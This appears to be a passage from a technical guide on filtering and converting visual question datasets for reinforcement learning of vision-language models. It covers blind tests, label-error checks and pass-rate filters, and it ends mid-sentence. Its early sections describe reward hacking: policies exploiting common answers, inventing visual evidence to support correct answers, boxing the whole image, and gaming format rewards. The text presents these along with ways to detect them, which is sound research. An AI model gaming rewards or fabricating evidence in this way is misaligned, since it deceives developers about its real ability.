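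Nobody seems to have measured how much reward in visual training comes from common answers. The closest evidence comes from *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text Debiased Hint GRPO* (2025), which found that a model can ignore the image and answer from the text alone after GRPO training. Giving common answers is one way to do that. Anyone converting a dataset can at least calculate what a policy would score by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, and balance the answers if that score is high.

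### Right answers with invented evidence

Yao and colleagues also show a case where the policy answers a chart question correctly but makes up the visual evidence for it. In a hypothetical example, a chart has no printed values, and the question asks which region's sales grew fastest. The policy correctly answers "Asia" but cites a nonexistent label of 48 million above Asia's last bar. The verifier compares only "Asia" with the reference, so the response gets the full reward, and GRPO reinforces the invented label along with the answer.

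*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a text-only study, tested how well such a verifier distinguishes faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The task was to explain decisions that follow from executable rules, so a program could check exactly whether an explanation cited the right rules. A verifier that checked only the decision selected the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

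Images rarely come with rules that a program can execute, so an exact check of this kind is seldom possible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes several substitutes, such as rewarding intermediate steps or blocking updates from responses that fail a perception test. These checks can also have loopholes, as the keyword bonus did.

The survey also describes policies that exploit how a program scores locations, for example by drawing a box around the entire image. If the reward only checked whether the box contained the small surveillance camera in Vero-600K, this would always succeed. With intersection over union, the same box would score 0.0004, because the reference box covers 400 of the image's million square units.

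### Better short answers, worse descriptions

Reward and accuracy can rise together while the model loses an ability that the reward doesn't measure. In Vero, for example, training without open-ended data led to terse answers, and the captioning and instruction-following score fell from 64.8 to 26.8. With open-ended data, the score reached 70.6.

Sarch and colleagues also trained separate models on each category of data and found that the loss wasn't due to one unusual dataset. Every category except captioning and instruction following lowered that score, by 15.8 to 35.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and by 6.9 to 13.9 points for the newer Qwen3-VL. Training on captioning and instruction following alone made Qwen2.5-VL worse at everything else. A mixture of all six categories improved all six scores for both models with the same total of 100,000 samples, so the variety of the data mattered more than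 the amount.

The format reward has to allow for this variety. If every response needed a box, the policy would have to put one in its captions too. Sarch and colleagues require a box only for short answers and tell the judge to penalize boxes around explanations. For open-ended questions, the GLM developers give a minimal reward to any response that contains their answer markers.

### Signs during training

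Format and accuracy need separate curves because the total reward can rise while accuracy stays flat. With Vero's weights, if accuracy stays at 30% while the average format score rises from 0.5 to 1, the total reward rises from 0.34 to 0.44. Better formatting can also raise the accuracy curve. If the policy answers 40% of questions correctly but boxes only three quarters of those answers, a verifier that reads only boxed answers measures 30% accuracy. Once the policy boxes them all, the verifier measures 40%, although the policy answers no more questions correctly than before. A judge that reads whole responses would have measured 40% both times.

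Another way to separate the two effects is to train a copy of the model with a format reward alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), a text-only paper, used this baseline to check that its method did more than teach models where to put their answers.

**A second verifier.** Huang and colleagues detected the policy exploiting their verifier by having GPT-4o also grade its responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. A policy that has really improved should score well with both the training verifier and the panel.

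*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained text-only models on medical questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. With the weak verifier, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong verifier, the score kept rising until the end of training. Regular tests during training would show when to stop, whereas a single test at the end would show only a smaller gain.

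Yao and colleagues compare each response with one that the model gave before reinforcement learning. They calculate the share of hacks among the responses whose reward went up, which they call the newly rewarded failure rate. If 20% of all responses are hacks but 35% of those with a higher reward are, then hacks were more likely than other responses to gain reward. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the model is getting worse overall. In their safety experiments, the newly rewarded failure rate was above the overall hack rate even for some models whose average quality had improved.

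**Changes in the answers.** A developer can easily track the share of "yes" answers, the most common count, the number of boxes and the length of responses, but these figures reveal only the shortcuts that someone has thought to look for. KL divergence is more general. It measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, and that a policy can exploit a flaw while barely changing the KL divergence. For example, switching from "no" to "yes" at the end of a long response changes only one word.

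Any of these checks might have missed Vero's terse answers if they covered only short-answer questions, because its answers to those questions were improving. A developer also has to test the model on captions and open-ended requests to notice the problem during training.

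## Removing questions that can be answered without the image

A policy can earn the full reward without using the image if the question can be answered from the text alone. People who convert datasets therefore try to remove such questions before training, usually by giving a model only the text and counting how often it still answers correctly.

### Why some questions don't need the image

| Cause | Example | How a model can answer without the image |
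|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | How many stages are in the development of a mosquito? | All mosquitoes have four. |
| Text that restates the figure | The problem about three parallel lines and two angles in the ratio 3:7 | A likely guess about the angles' positions leads to 126. |
| Telling options | Who wrote this book? | Only one of the four names comes with professional qualifications. |
| Skewed answers | What color is the toilet? | Most toilets are white. |
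| Memorized items | An exam problem that is on the web with its solution | The model may have seen both in its training data. |

The mosquito and the toilet are examples from *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatBench paper. It also gives a problem whose text is complete without a picture: how many times does Mary write the digit 2 when she writes the numbers from 1 to 30? (The answer is 13.)

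MathVerse, a visual mathematics benchmark, presents its problems in versions that vary in how much information the text contains. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on blank images, also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVerse with blank images. Replacing the original images with blank ones lowered accuracy only from 54.8% to 50.5% on the versions with the most text, but from 45.8% to 23.9% on those with most of the information in the diagram.

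### Testing a question without its image

The usual test has five steps:

1. Remove the image or replace it with a blank canvas, and keep the question and any options.
2. Instruct the model to answer anyway.
3. Ask several times, with the options in a new order each time.
4. Compare the number of correct answers with what guessing would produce.
5. Drop the question if the number reaches a threshold that guessing rarely reaches.

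The instruction to answer matters because some models give no answer when the image is missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images, so we learn little from the test about what it could have guessed. Shuffling the answer options matters because a model that always picks C would otherwise get all eight tries right whenever C is the stored answer.

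With four options and eight tries, a model that guesses gets two right on average and, as calculated earlier, nearly always gets at least one. A single success is therefore no evidence that the question is blind-solvable. The chance of *k* or more lucky successes is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{8} \binom{8}{j}\, 0.25^{\,j}\; 0.75^{\,8-j}$$

For five or more, this is 2.7%. The threshold also determines how many blind-solvable questions the test catches:

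| Correct answers needed to drop the question | Dropped if the model only guesses | Dropped if it is right half the time | Dropped if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | 32% | 86% | over 99% |
| 4 | 11% | 64% | 99% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 36% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 14% | 80% |

A threshold of five rarely drops a question because of lucky guesses, but it keeps almost two-thirds of the questions that the model answers correctly without the image half the time. Using 16 tries and a threshold of eight removes 60% of those questions instead of 36%, and still drops only 2.7% of the questions where the model is just guessing.

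Evaluation studies use very different thresholds. *CaptionQA* (2025) drops a multiple-choice question if accuracy without the image is slightly above chance for its number of options. *MMGist* (2026) averages the accuracy of five models and drops yes/no questions above 80% and other questions above 50%, which removed 40.7% of its pool. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) drops a question if any of the models under study answers it correctly with a white canvas in place of the image. The paper had already removed yes/no and either/or questions, for which this rule would be too strict because they are easy to guess.

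A converter may also want to know how far a whole dataset depends on its images. Dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them is misleading, because both figures include lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level *c* from both:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Without images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, so the two benchmarks appear to depend about equally on their images. After the correction, the model kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse.

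### What DatBench found

The largest test of this kind concerns evaluation data. Joshi and colleagues gave their 27 models only the text of the questions in their evaluation suite. They set a threshold for each dataset, which is the number of models that must answer a question correctly before the filter removes it:

| Group of datasets | Thresholds, out of 27 models | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
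| General questions | VQA-v2: 1; MMBench and MMMU-Pro: 6 | 72.1% |
| Charts | All datasets: 1 | 48.0% |
| Mathematics and logic | Open questions in MathVision and MathVista: 1; all others: 6 | 47.8% |
| Counting | CountBench: 4; TallyQA: 6 | 41.6% |
| Locating objects | All datasets: 1 | 27.7% |
| Spatial questions | MME-RealWorld: 1; RealWorldQA: 8 | 19.0% |
| All nine groups | | 53.9% |

Their best-known result is that models can answer over 70% of VQA-v2 without the image. VQA-v2 supplies 214,354 of the 220,413 general questions, so the group's total implies that the share for VQA-v2 is between 71% and 74%. The threshold is one, so a question counts as answerable if *at least one* of 27 models got it right, and any single model may have answered fewer than 70%. VQA-v2 has many yes/no questions, and the filter removes nearly all of them because at least one of 27 guessing models will almost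 certainly be right.

The higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions don't fully solve this problem. If 27 models guessed independently on questions with four options, they would give an average of 6.75 correct answers per question, and a threshold of six would remove more than half of the questions even though no model knew the answers.

Models' average accuracy on counting questions was 60.2 points higher with images than without, so counting clearly depends on the image. Yet the filter removed 41.6% of the counting questions. On mathematics questions, images raised average accuracy by only 13.0 points. A filter this strict can work for an evaluation suite that has more questions than it needs, but it might remove many useful questions from a training set.

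### Training sets that apply a filter

Several recent reinforcement learning datasets have passed through a blind test, such as the one described earlier for *CapRL*.

*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced 2,118 questions to 691 by giving three models two tries each without the image. The final training set has 641 questions. The policy is a text-only model that must query a separate vision-language model for each visual fact, so a question that can be answered without the image would let it skip those queries.

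*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to write questions from a structured description of each image. A model then tries each question four times without the image, and the filter drops the question if more than two answers are correct. A question that the model answers correctly half the time without the image would still pass 69% of the time. Training on the resulting set raised average scores on ten benchmarks by up to 3.2 points, but the set had also passed through two other filters.

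*UNIBROWSE* (Wei, Zong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that searches the web, and requires that each question be unanswerable without the image. When the answer is in an image, a judge model looks for a visible attribute, such as the color of a logo, that the text evidence doesn't mention. A policy then can't read the answer in the text, but it could still guess a common color.

Other widely used training data depend on images much less. Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested two models on a sample of ViRL39K, the source of ReVeL's training questions. On the questions without answer options, Gemma-3 scored 43.0% with images and 31.2% without, so it kept almost three-quarters of its accuracy. InternVL3-9B kept about half. A model in Vero's pipeline flags questions that are irrelevant to their image (Sarch and colleagues), but a relevant question can still be answered without seeing the image.

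There is little direct evidence that filtering improves reinforcement learning. The closest is the 1.1-point gap between accepted and rejected questions in *CapRL*, but some of the rejected questions were too hard even with the image. *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026) found a larger effect in supervised fine-tuning. It selected 10% and 15% of the VISION-FLAN dataset to avoid questions that a model can answer through language shortcuts. Training on these subsets gave results 3.5% and 4.8% better than training on the full dataset.

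A converter can keep questions that are answerable without the image. *Data Metabolism* (2025), which covers general training data, turns 70% of them into text-only questions and leaves the rest unchanged. Text-only questions can still help train reasoning, and they don't reward the policy for ignoring an image.

### Training with the images taken away

If a policy needed the pictures to learn from visual questions, training without them should bring no improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GRPO on three datasets: Geometry3K, a mixed set of 7,000 visual mathematics problems called MMR1-V0, and CLEVR, a set of questions about synthetic scenes. They trained one copy of each model on the real images and another on blank ones, then tested both on four mathematics benchmarks with real images:

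| Model and training data | Before training | Real images | Blank images | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Geometry3K | 39.7 | 44.7 | 42.3 | 50% |
| 3B, MMR1-V0 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 83% |
| 3B, CLEVR | 39.7 | 43.2 | 42.2 | 72% |
| 7B, Geometry3K | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 86% |
| 7B, MMR1-V0 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 88% |
| 7B, CLEVR | 50.9 | 51.9 | 52.4 | all of it |

At least half of the gain remained in every case. The larger 7B model scored slightly higher on Geometry3K with randomly mismatched images (54.2) than with the correct ones (53.5). However, its total gains are small, so the exact shares are unreliable for this model.

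Ye, Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with larger gains and three runs per condition. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K and tested it on held-out problems with their real diagrams. Accuracy rose by 23.8 points after training with the diagrams, 13.7 points after training with no images, and 12.5 points after training with plain gray images. Training with no images therefore produced 57% of the gain from training with diagrams, and training with gray images produced 52%. For the 7B model, training with gray images produced 78% of the gain.

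Learning to present answers properly doesn't explain this, because blind training kept about half of the gain even on problems where the program could already extract an answer from the untrained model. The trained models also needed the diagrams in the test, since no condition gained more than five points without them. Blind training seems to have made the models better at using what they could already see, probably by improving their reasoning.

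A blind test offers only a limited guarantee. *Inter-GPS* reports that nearly all Geometry3K problems need their diagrams, so almost the whole dataset should pass the test. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 7.6% of the problems correctly with blank images, through luck or a good assumption, and GRPO could reinforce those answers.

### Questions whose answer is only in the picture

To test whether better questions would change this, Ye, Jiang and colleagues built a training set of 2,880 questions about plots of labeled points. A typical question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" A program draws each plot in two versions. In one pair, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first version and (6, −1) in the second, so a policy that ignores the picture can't answer both correctly. Other pairs change the picture without changing the answer, so the policy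 must also learn which changes to ignore.

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly without the image in 0.3% of tries. Training with real images for 30 steps raised its accuracy on harder plots from 42.5% to 74.0%, and 100 steps raised it to 87.5%. Training with gray images for 30 steps produced essentially none of the gain, and four separate runs gave the same result.

They also trained a version with the real images and a caption of each one in the prompt. The policy could read the answer in the caption, and it earned almost full reward, as before. But its accuracy on new plots without captions rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the same training without captions. Because the images and questions were identical, this is the clearest evidence that a policy learns less from the image when it can answer the question from text. The experiment tested one skill on synthetic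 plots, and the result might be different for photographs.

Training only on such questions lowered the model's accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions from 50.9% to 41.9% after 30 steps. A mixture of one-third plot questions and two-thirds ViRL39K avoided this loss, reaching 51.9% accuracy, and still gave over 80% of the gain on the plots. Training on ViRL39K alone raised accuracy on its held-out questions to 54.8% but brought no gain on the plots. A converter therefore doesn't need to make every question depend strictly on its image, as long as enough of them do.

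### What a blind test misses

**Which questions are removed depends on the model used to test them.** For 46.1% of the 4,751 evaluation questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Leaving out one model lowered that share to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on which one. A filter based on a small model will miss questions that a larger policy can answer from prior knowledge. The policy can also get better at answering without the image during training. For example, the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' 7B model on Geometry3K problems with blank images rose from 9.7% to 14.1%.

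**A question can need the image only slightly.** Suppose a model gives "brown" a 40% probability when asked the color of a horse it can't see, and 90% once it sees the photograph. The question would usually pass a threshold of five in eight, although the model was already close to the answer. *VisNec* (2026), which selects data for supervised fine-tuning, replaces the pass-or-fail test with a score:

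$$S = \mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$$

Here ℒ is the model's loss on the reference answer, computed with and without the image. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the horse question scores 0.8. A question whose answer rises from 1% to 90% probability when the image is added scores 4.5. A score near 0 means the image adds nothing, and a negative score suggests the image and the answer don't match.

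A question can get a high score even when its image is easy to read. *See2Think* (2026), an evaluation study, also removes questions that a model answers correctly from a written description of the image in at least three of five tries. This filter would often be too strict for training. It would probably remove the question about what the horse is carrying, because any good description mentions the hay.

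**Filtering can create a new shortcut.** Suppose that 90 of 100 questions about the color of a toilet have the answer "white". A model that can't see the images answers "white" every time, so the filter drops those 90 questions and keeps the ten about toilets of other colors. A policy trained on the remaining questions can learn that toilets are never white. Pairing each question with two images that lead to different answers, as in the plots, avoids this problem.

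**The policy can learn new shortcuts during training.** A blind test before training only measures the shortcuts that the model used for the test can already use. After thousands of questions, a policy may have learned which counts are common or how a generator writes its distractors. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) found that a video model's reliance on a shortcut can rise within about a dozen training steps. The model increasingly gave the same answer when the frames were shuffled. A penalty for this worked much better before the rise than after it, so a developer would have to start testing the current policy early in training and repeat the test often.

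## Removing wrong answers and choosing the right difficulty

A question that depends entirely on its image can still be useless for training because its reference answer is wrong. It can also be useless because the policy always or never answers it correctly, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. Converters filter out both kinds of question, but the two filters conflict because the questions a model never answers correctly are the hardest in a dataset and also the most likely to have wrong reference answers.

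### Why never-solved questions are suspect

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, and 5% of the reference answers are wrong. A model tries every question several times. It fails every attempt on 10% of the correctly labeled questions, because they are too hard, and on 95% of the mislabeled ones, because it would be marked correct only if it made the same mistake as the annotator.

| Reference answer | Questions | Never solved | Solved at least once |
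|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 950 | 95 | 855 |
| Wrong | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| **Share that is wrong** | **5%** | **33%** | **0.3%** |

A third of the never-solved questions are mislabeled, so training on the hardest questions raises the label error rate several times over. Dropping every never-solved question removes nearly all the errors, but it also removes 95 good hard questions.

At first, the never-solved mislabeled questions produce no gradient and only waste computation. The other 2.5 do more harm, because some rollouts match the wrong answer and GRPO reinforces those rollouts. A never-solved question can also become harmful later, if the policy starts to make the annotator's mistake.

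*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatBench paper, reports real figures of this kind for evaluation data. The researchers collected the questions that all 27 of their models got wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then used each image, question and reference answer to judge whether the question was ambiguous, the reference answer was wrong, or the image was too blurry to answer from.

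| Dataset | Questions | All 27 models wrong | Judged faulty | Share of dataset removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 512 | 220 | 7.2% |
| VQA-v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7% |

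Across all the datasets, the judge rejected about 70% of the questions that every model had failed, partly because it was instructed to reject any question when in doubt. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters, so the true error rate among questions that a frontier model never solves could be quite different.

The paper's best-known figure is that it discarded up to 42.07% of a dataset. The detailed counts show that this is the total for three spatial datasets together, although the introduction attributes it to the autonomous driving questions. Sharper images alone would not have saved most of the removed spatial questions, because the judge marked 92% of them as ambiguous and only 50% as too low in resolution (a question could have several faults). A later section of the paper nevertheless attributes the removals mostly to low resolution.

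### Finding wrong answers

The most direct check is to have people read a sample. The 50-example audit by Sarch and colleagues would pass a dataset with 10% errors about 11% of the time. With 200 examples, it would pass such a dataset less than 1% of the time.

A larger sample doesn't help if readers disagree about what counts as an error. The team behind VeriSciQA found errors in 37 of 100 items from ArXivQA, yet ArXivQA passed the audit for Vero-600K and supplies 12,225 of its samples. Luck in sampling can't explain a gap this large, so the two groups probably applied different standards. (Later filters may have removed some of the bad items from Vero-600K.)

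An audit gives only an error rate. To find the individual errors, a developer can have several strong models answer each question and compare their answers. Suppose a dataset stores 54 as the answer to the parallel-line problem, but the correct answer is 126. If strong models answer 126 in every rollout, the label is probably wrong. If they answer 63, 90, 108 and 126, the question is more likely to be hard or unclear. Models can misread a picture in the same way, so their agreement is a reason to check the label rather than overwrite it.

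Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared a weak model with a strong one. Their dataset, Guru, is text-only and covers six areas, including mathematics, code and tables. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a larger Qwen3 model tried each question 16 times, and two of the resulting rules target wrong labels:

- **The strong model never succeeds.** The question may be ambiguous, mislabeled or impossible to answer without tools.
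- **The weak model succeeds more often than the strong one.** Cheng and colleagues found that this often meant a wrong reference answer. They suspect that the weak model had memorized the flawed question and answer from its earlier training.

The second rule catches mislabeled questions that a search for never-solved ones would miss, but it needs a strong model that is much better than the weak one. If both models solve a question half the time, the weak one will score higher by chance in 43% of cases. If the strong model instead solves it 80% of the time, this falls to about 2%.

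### Vero's question filter

Sarch and colleagues also screened individual questions with a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct. They gave it each question with its image, had it check for five faults, and removed any question with at least one.

| Fault | What the model looks for | Example of a removed question |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The image doesn't show what the question is about | The citizenship of "the subject of this image", which is a micrograph of chromosomes |
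| Ambiguity | The question is vague or isn't a question | When "the place in this image" was created, for a cemetery with a tower and many graves |
| Language | The question requires reading a language other than English | – |
| Unverifiability | The visible content doesn't lead to one objective answer | Which museum collection a portrait belongs to |
| Excess precision | The image can't support the number requested | A share of 20.76% in a pie chart with no percentages |

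The filter's instructions don't include the reference answer, so the model can reject a question that has no good answer but can't detect a wrong reference answer to a good question. The filter complements the label checks above but can't replace them.

Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on filtered and unfiltered data from each category:

| Category | Unfiltered | With the question filter | Change |
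|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks and actions | 56.3 | 58.2 | +1.9 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 62.5 | 63.0 | +0.5 |
| Charts and text in images | 60.0 | 60.1 | +0.1 |
| Locating, counting and searching | 54.7 | 54.1 | −0.6 |
| Science and mathematics | 45.4 | 43.6 | −1.8 |

The changes average almost exactly zero. Sarch and colleagues call the effects mixed and mention the gain on spatial tasks and the small loss on locating and counting. They don't discuss the loss in science and mathematics, which is three times as large as the loss they mention and nearly cancels the spatial gain. They still applied the filter to every suitable category, reasoning that the largest gains outweigh the small losses.

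The unverifiability rule may explain the loss, because it rejects any question that needs outside knowledge unless the question is in the knowledge and recognition category. Many science questions need outside knowledge, as do those in MMMU-Pro, which supplies two of the four science benchmarks. If the rule is the cause, the filter removed good questions that resembled the test questions. Anyone converting a dataset could avoid this by changing the rule for science questions and then reading a sample of what the filter rejects.

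### Filtering by pass rate before training

To filter for difficulty, a developer samples several rollouts per question, usually from the model about to be trained, and keeps the questions whose pass rate falls in a chosen range. The simplest range excludes only 0% and 100%, where GRPO has no gradient. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) used this rule for Metis, a vision-language model that can run code and search the web. They kept questions with one to seven correct rollouts out of eight, which left about 5,000.

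*S1-VL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images, trained on two reinforcement learning datasets that treat never-solved questions in opposite ways. For ordinary reasoning, its developers kept 20,000 questions with a pass rate below 0.4 in ten tries. They state no lower limit, so the rule as written keeps questions that were never solved. For questions where the model can crop or enlarge the image, they dropped those that a temporary model failed in all 16 rollouts, because such questions probably had faulty data.

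| Dataset | Tries per question | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Metis (Yan and colleagues) | 8 | 1 to 7 correct |
| *S1-VL*, reasoning | 10 | 0 to 3 correct |
| *S1-VL*, image operations | 16 | At least 1 correct |
| Guru, text-only (Cheng and colleagues) | 16 for each of two models | Weak model at most 14, strong model at least 1 and no fewer than the weak one |

The first *S1-VL* rule is the riskiest if nobody has checked the labels. Suppose that in the example above, the model solves another 200 questions one to three times in ten. Keeping these and the questions it never solves gives a training set of about 340, of which 14% are mislabeled, nearly three times the share in the original data.

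Cheng and colleagues used stricter limits in some areas. They removed mathematics problems that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time if its pass rate was no more than 6/16 above the weak model's. For science, where a small language model served as the verifier, they required a gap of at least 0.5 between the two pass rates, which left 3,600 of 31,700 questions. The gap is meant to show how much there is to learn. If a strong model can solve a question and a weak one can't, the answer is probably right and the skill can probably be learned.

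A few tries give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. Yan and colleagues' filter drops a question if all eight tries fail, which happens 66% of the time when the policy's pass rate is 5%. But they trained with 16 rollouts per question, and at that pass rate at least one of the 16 would succeed 56% of the time. So the filter must have removed some questions that would often have produced a gradient. Using as many tries in the filter as in training would remove fewer of these questions.

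### Does harder data help?

Cheng and colleagues tested their difficulty filter on the mathematics data. They trained the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Base for up to 200 steps on either the full set or the filtered, harder one, and took the best score from each run:

| Benchmark | Full set | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24, mathematics | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| AMC, mathematics | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| MATH500, mathematics | 75.8 | 78.6 |
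| HumanEval, code | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, code | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab, tables | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHierTT, tables | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Filtering improved scores on all three mathematics tests, but the model lost 9.2 points on HumanEval, an easy coding test. Its accuracy on HumanEval and HiTab fell sharply partway through training. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strict difficulty filtering is reasonable for a model used only for mathematics but risky for a general one. The filter also removed suspected wrong labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the mathematics gain came from harder questions and how much from more accurate labels.

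Favoring difficult categories can also reduce the gains from training on visual data. When Sarch and colleagues gave more training samples to categories with low accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gained 5.2 points on average, compared with 5.8 when every category had an equal share. Science and mathematics did slightly better with the difficulty weighting, but charts and text in images gained 6.8 points instead of 8.6.

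### How guessing hides bad questions

Pass rates are much less informative for multiple-choice questions. If the policy can't solve a four-option question, perhaps because the image is too blurred, and guesses at random, its pass rate will be about 25%, the same as for a hard but useful open-answer question. Yan and colleagues' rule would keep this question 90% of the time, the *S1-VL* rule for reasoning would keep it 78% of the time, and the rule that requires one success in 16 would keep it 99% of the time.

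When a question's stored answer is wrong, a policy that can see the true answer will consistently choose a different letter, so the question will show up as never solved. But if the image is too blurred for the policy to see the answer, it will sometimes pick the stored letter by luck, and the question will look moderately difficult.

A correction for guessing helps. Suppose the policy solves the question in a share *k* of its rollouts and guesses in the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its observed pass rate is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so

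$$k = \frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

For a question with four options, *c* is 0.25. With eight tries, the correction gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Observed pass rate | Corrected pass rate | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | below 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 63% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 17% | 32% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 50% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 83% | 0.04% |

Joshi and colleagues applied the same idea to their tests without images by setting higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions. None of the four pass-rate rules described above corrects for guessing.

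The pass rate is still noisy after the correction removes its bias. Keeping only questions with at least five correct rollouts out of eight removes nearly all questions the policy only guesses on. But if the policy can solve a question 20% of the time, lucky guesses raise its observed pass rate to about 40%, and the filter keeps the question only 17% of the time. Requiring at least 13 correct rollouts out of 32 still removes 96% of the pure guesses and keeps more than half of these hard questions, but it takes four times as many rollouts.

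The formula assumes that the policy guesses evenly among all the options. If the policy rules out two absurd distractors and guesses between the other two, it gets 50% right, and the corrected pass rate is 33% even though it never solved the question. If the question can be answered without seeing the options, a simpler solution is to remove them when measuring the pass rate.

A score of zero also means something different in each format. On an open-answer question, it may only mean that the question is hard. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses would all miss only 1% of the time. A policy that never picks the stored letter must therefore be favoring another option, either because that option is a very tempting distractor or because the stored label is wrong.

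### Filtering during training

A filter applied before training can't follow the policy as it improves. Meng and colleagues therefore filtered during training, with a method from an earlier project called PRIME:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample a group of rollouts for each from the current policy.
2. Count the correct rollouts.
3. Put the group in a buffer if the count lies between a lower and an upper limit. This excludes groups that are all correct or all wrong.
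4. Repeat until the buffer is full.
5. Update the policy on the buffer, empty it, and start again.

With this filter, the accuracy reward and response length grew fairly steadily. In the run without it, accuracy collapsed and responses became much shorter.

The excluded groups have no gradient from the accuracy reward, so it is not obvious why this happens. One likely reason is that without the filter, fewer and fewer groups contribute to each update, so a few unusual rollouts can determine its direction. The buffer keeps the number of useful groups constant.

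The accuracy curves may also exaggerate the filter's benefit. If the curve for the filtered run includes only the groups that passed, it can't reach zero, because each of those groups contains a correct answer. The response lengths are better evidence, since the filter doesn't prevent them from shrinking. Meng and colleagues also report sudden collapses while training their 32-billion-parameter model, for which they added a second stage of training. The filter may reduce the risk of collapse without removing it.

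Filtering during training discards many rollouts without using them in an update. If the share of useful questions falls from 40% to under 20%, as in *VL-Rethinker*, filling a buffer with 128 useful questions takes 320 questions at first and more than 640 later. Removing obviously bad questions before training saves much of this work.

The method doesn't check labels. It skips a mislabeled question while no rollout matches the incorrect label, but selects it as soon as one happens to. It also keeps selecting the blurred four-option question, because nine in ten groups of guesses will contain both right and wrong answers.

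### The order of the filters

Pass rates should be measured after any step that changes the question or its answer. If the reference answer is still "Option (C)" when the verifier requires "C", or if the verifier rejects a correct answer such as "a big heap of hay", the question will look unsolvable because correct answers are marked wrong. Removing the options or rewriting the stem also changes the difficulty, so a pass rate measured earlier no longer applies.

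Measuring pass rates late in the process also saves computation. Cheng and colleagues first removed duplicates and broken items and limited the size of large sources, which reduced 684,900 questions to 209,600. Having two models each try every remaining question 16 times would take about 6.7 million responses, compared with about 22 million for the original collection.

Pipelines usually check correctness before difficulty. For Metis, a judge model first rejected questions with damaged images, unclear wording or text that didn't match the picture, and then Yan and colleagues sampled rollouts. Filtering for hard questions first would leave a smaller set with a higher share of errors for the correctness check.

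Failures can still be useful for deciding which labels to check. In the example of 1,000 questions, checking only the 142 that were never solved would find 95% of the wrong labels with a seventh of the work. DatBench did this on a large scale. The judge examined about 20,000 of more than 460,000 questions, and the researchers kept those it confirmed as valid but very hard. They reserved up to 20% of their smaller benchmark for such questions to leave future models room to improve.

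During training, a developer could likewise set the confirmed questions aside and try them again later. Suppose that after some training, the policy in the example fails completely on only 2% of the correctly labeled questions instead of 10%. Repeating the filters would then recover 76 good questions that a single filter before training would have discarded permanently. The never-solved group would shrink to about 66 questions, 71% of them mislabeled, which makes the remaining errors easier to find.

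### How much label noise training tolerates

A wrong reference answer causes false negatives and may also cause false positives. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on language models, describes such noise by the rates of these two errors and points out that both can change during training. If the verifier rejects a share δ₋ of correct answers and accepts a share δ₊ of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 1 − δ₋ on average and a wrong one earns δ₊. Correct answers earn more as long as

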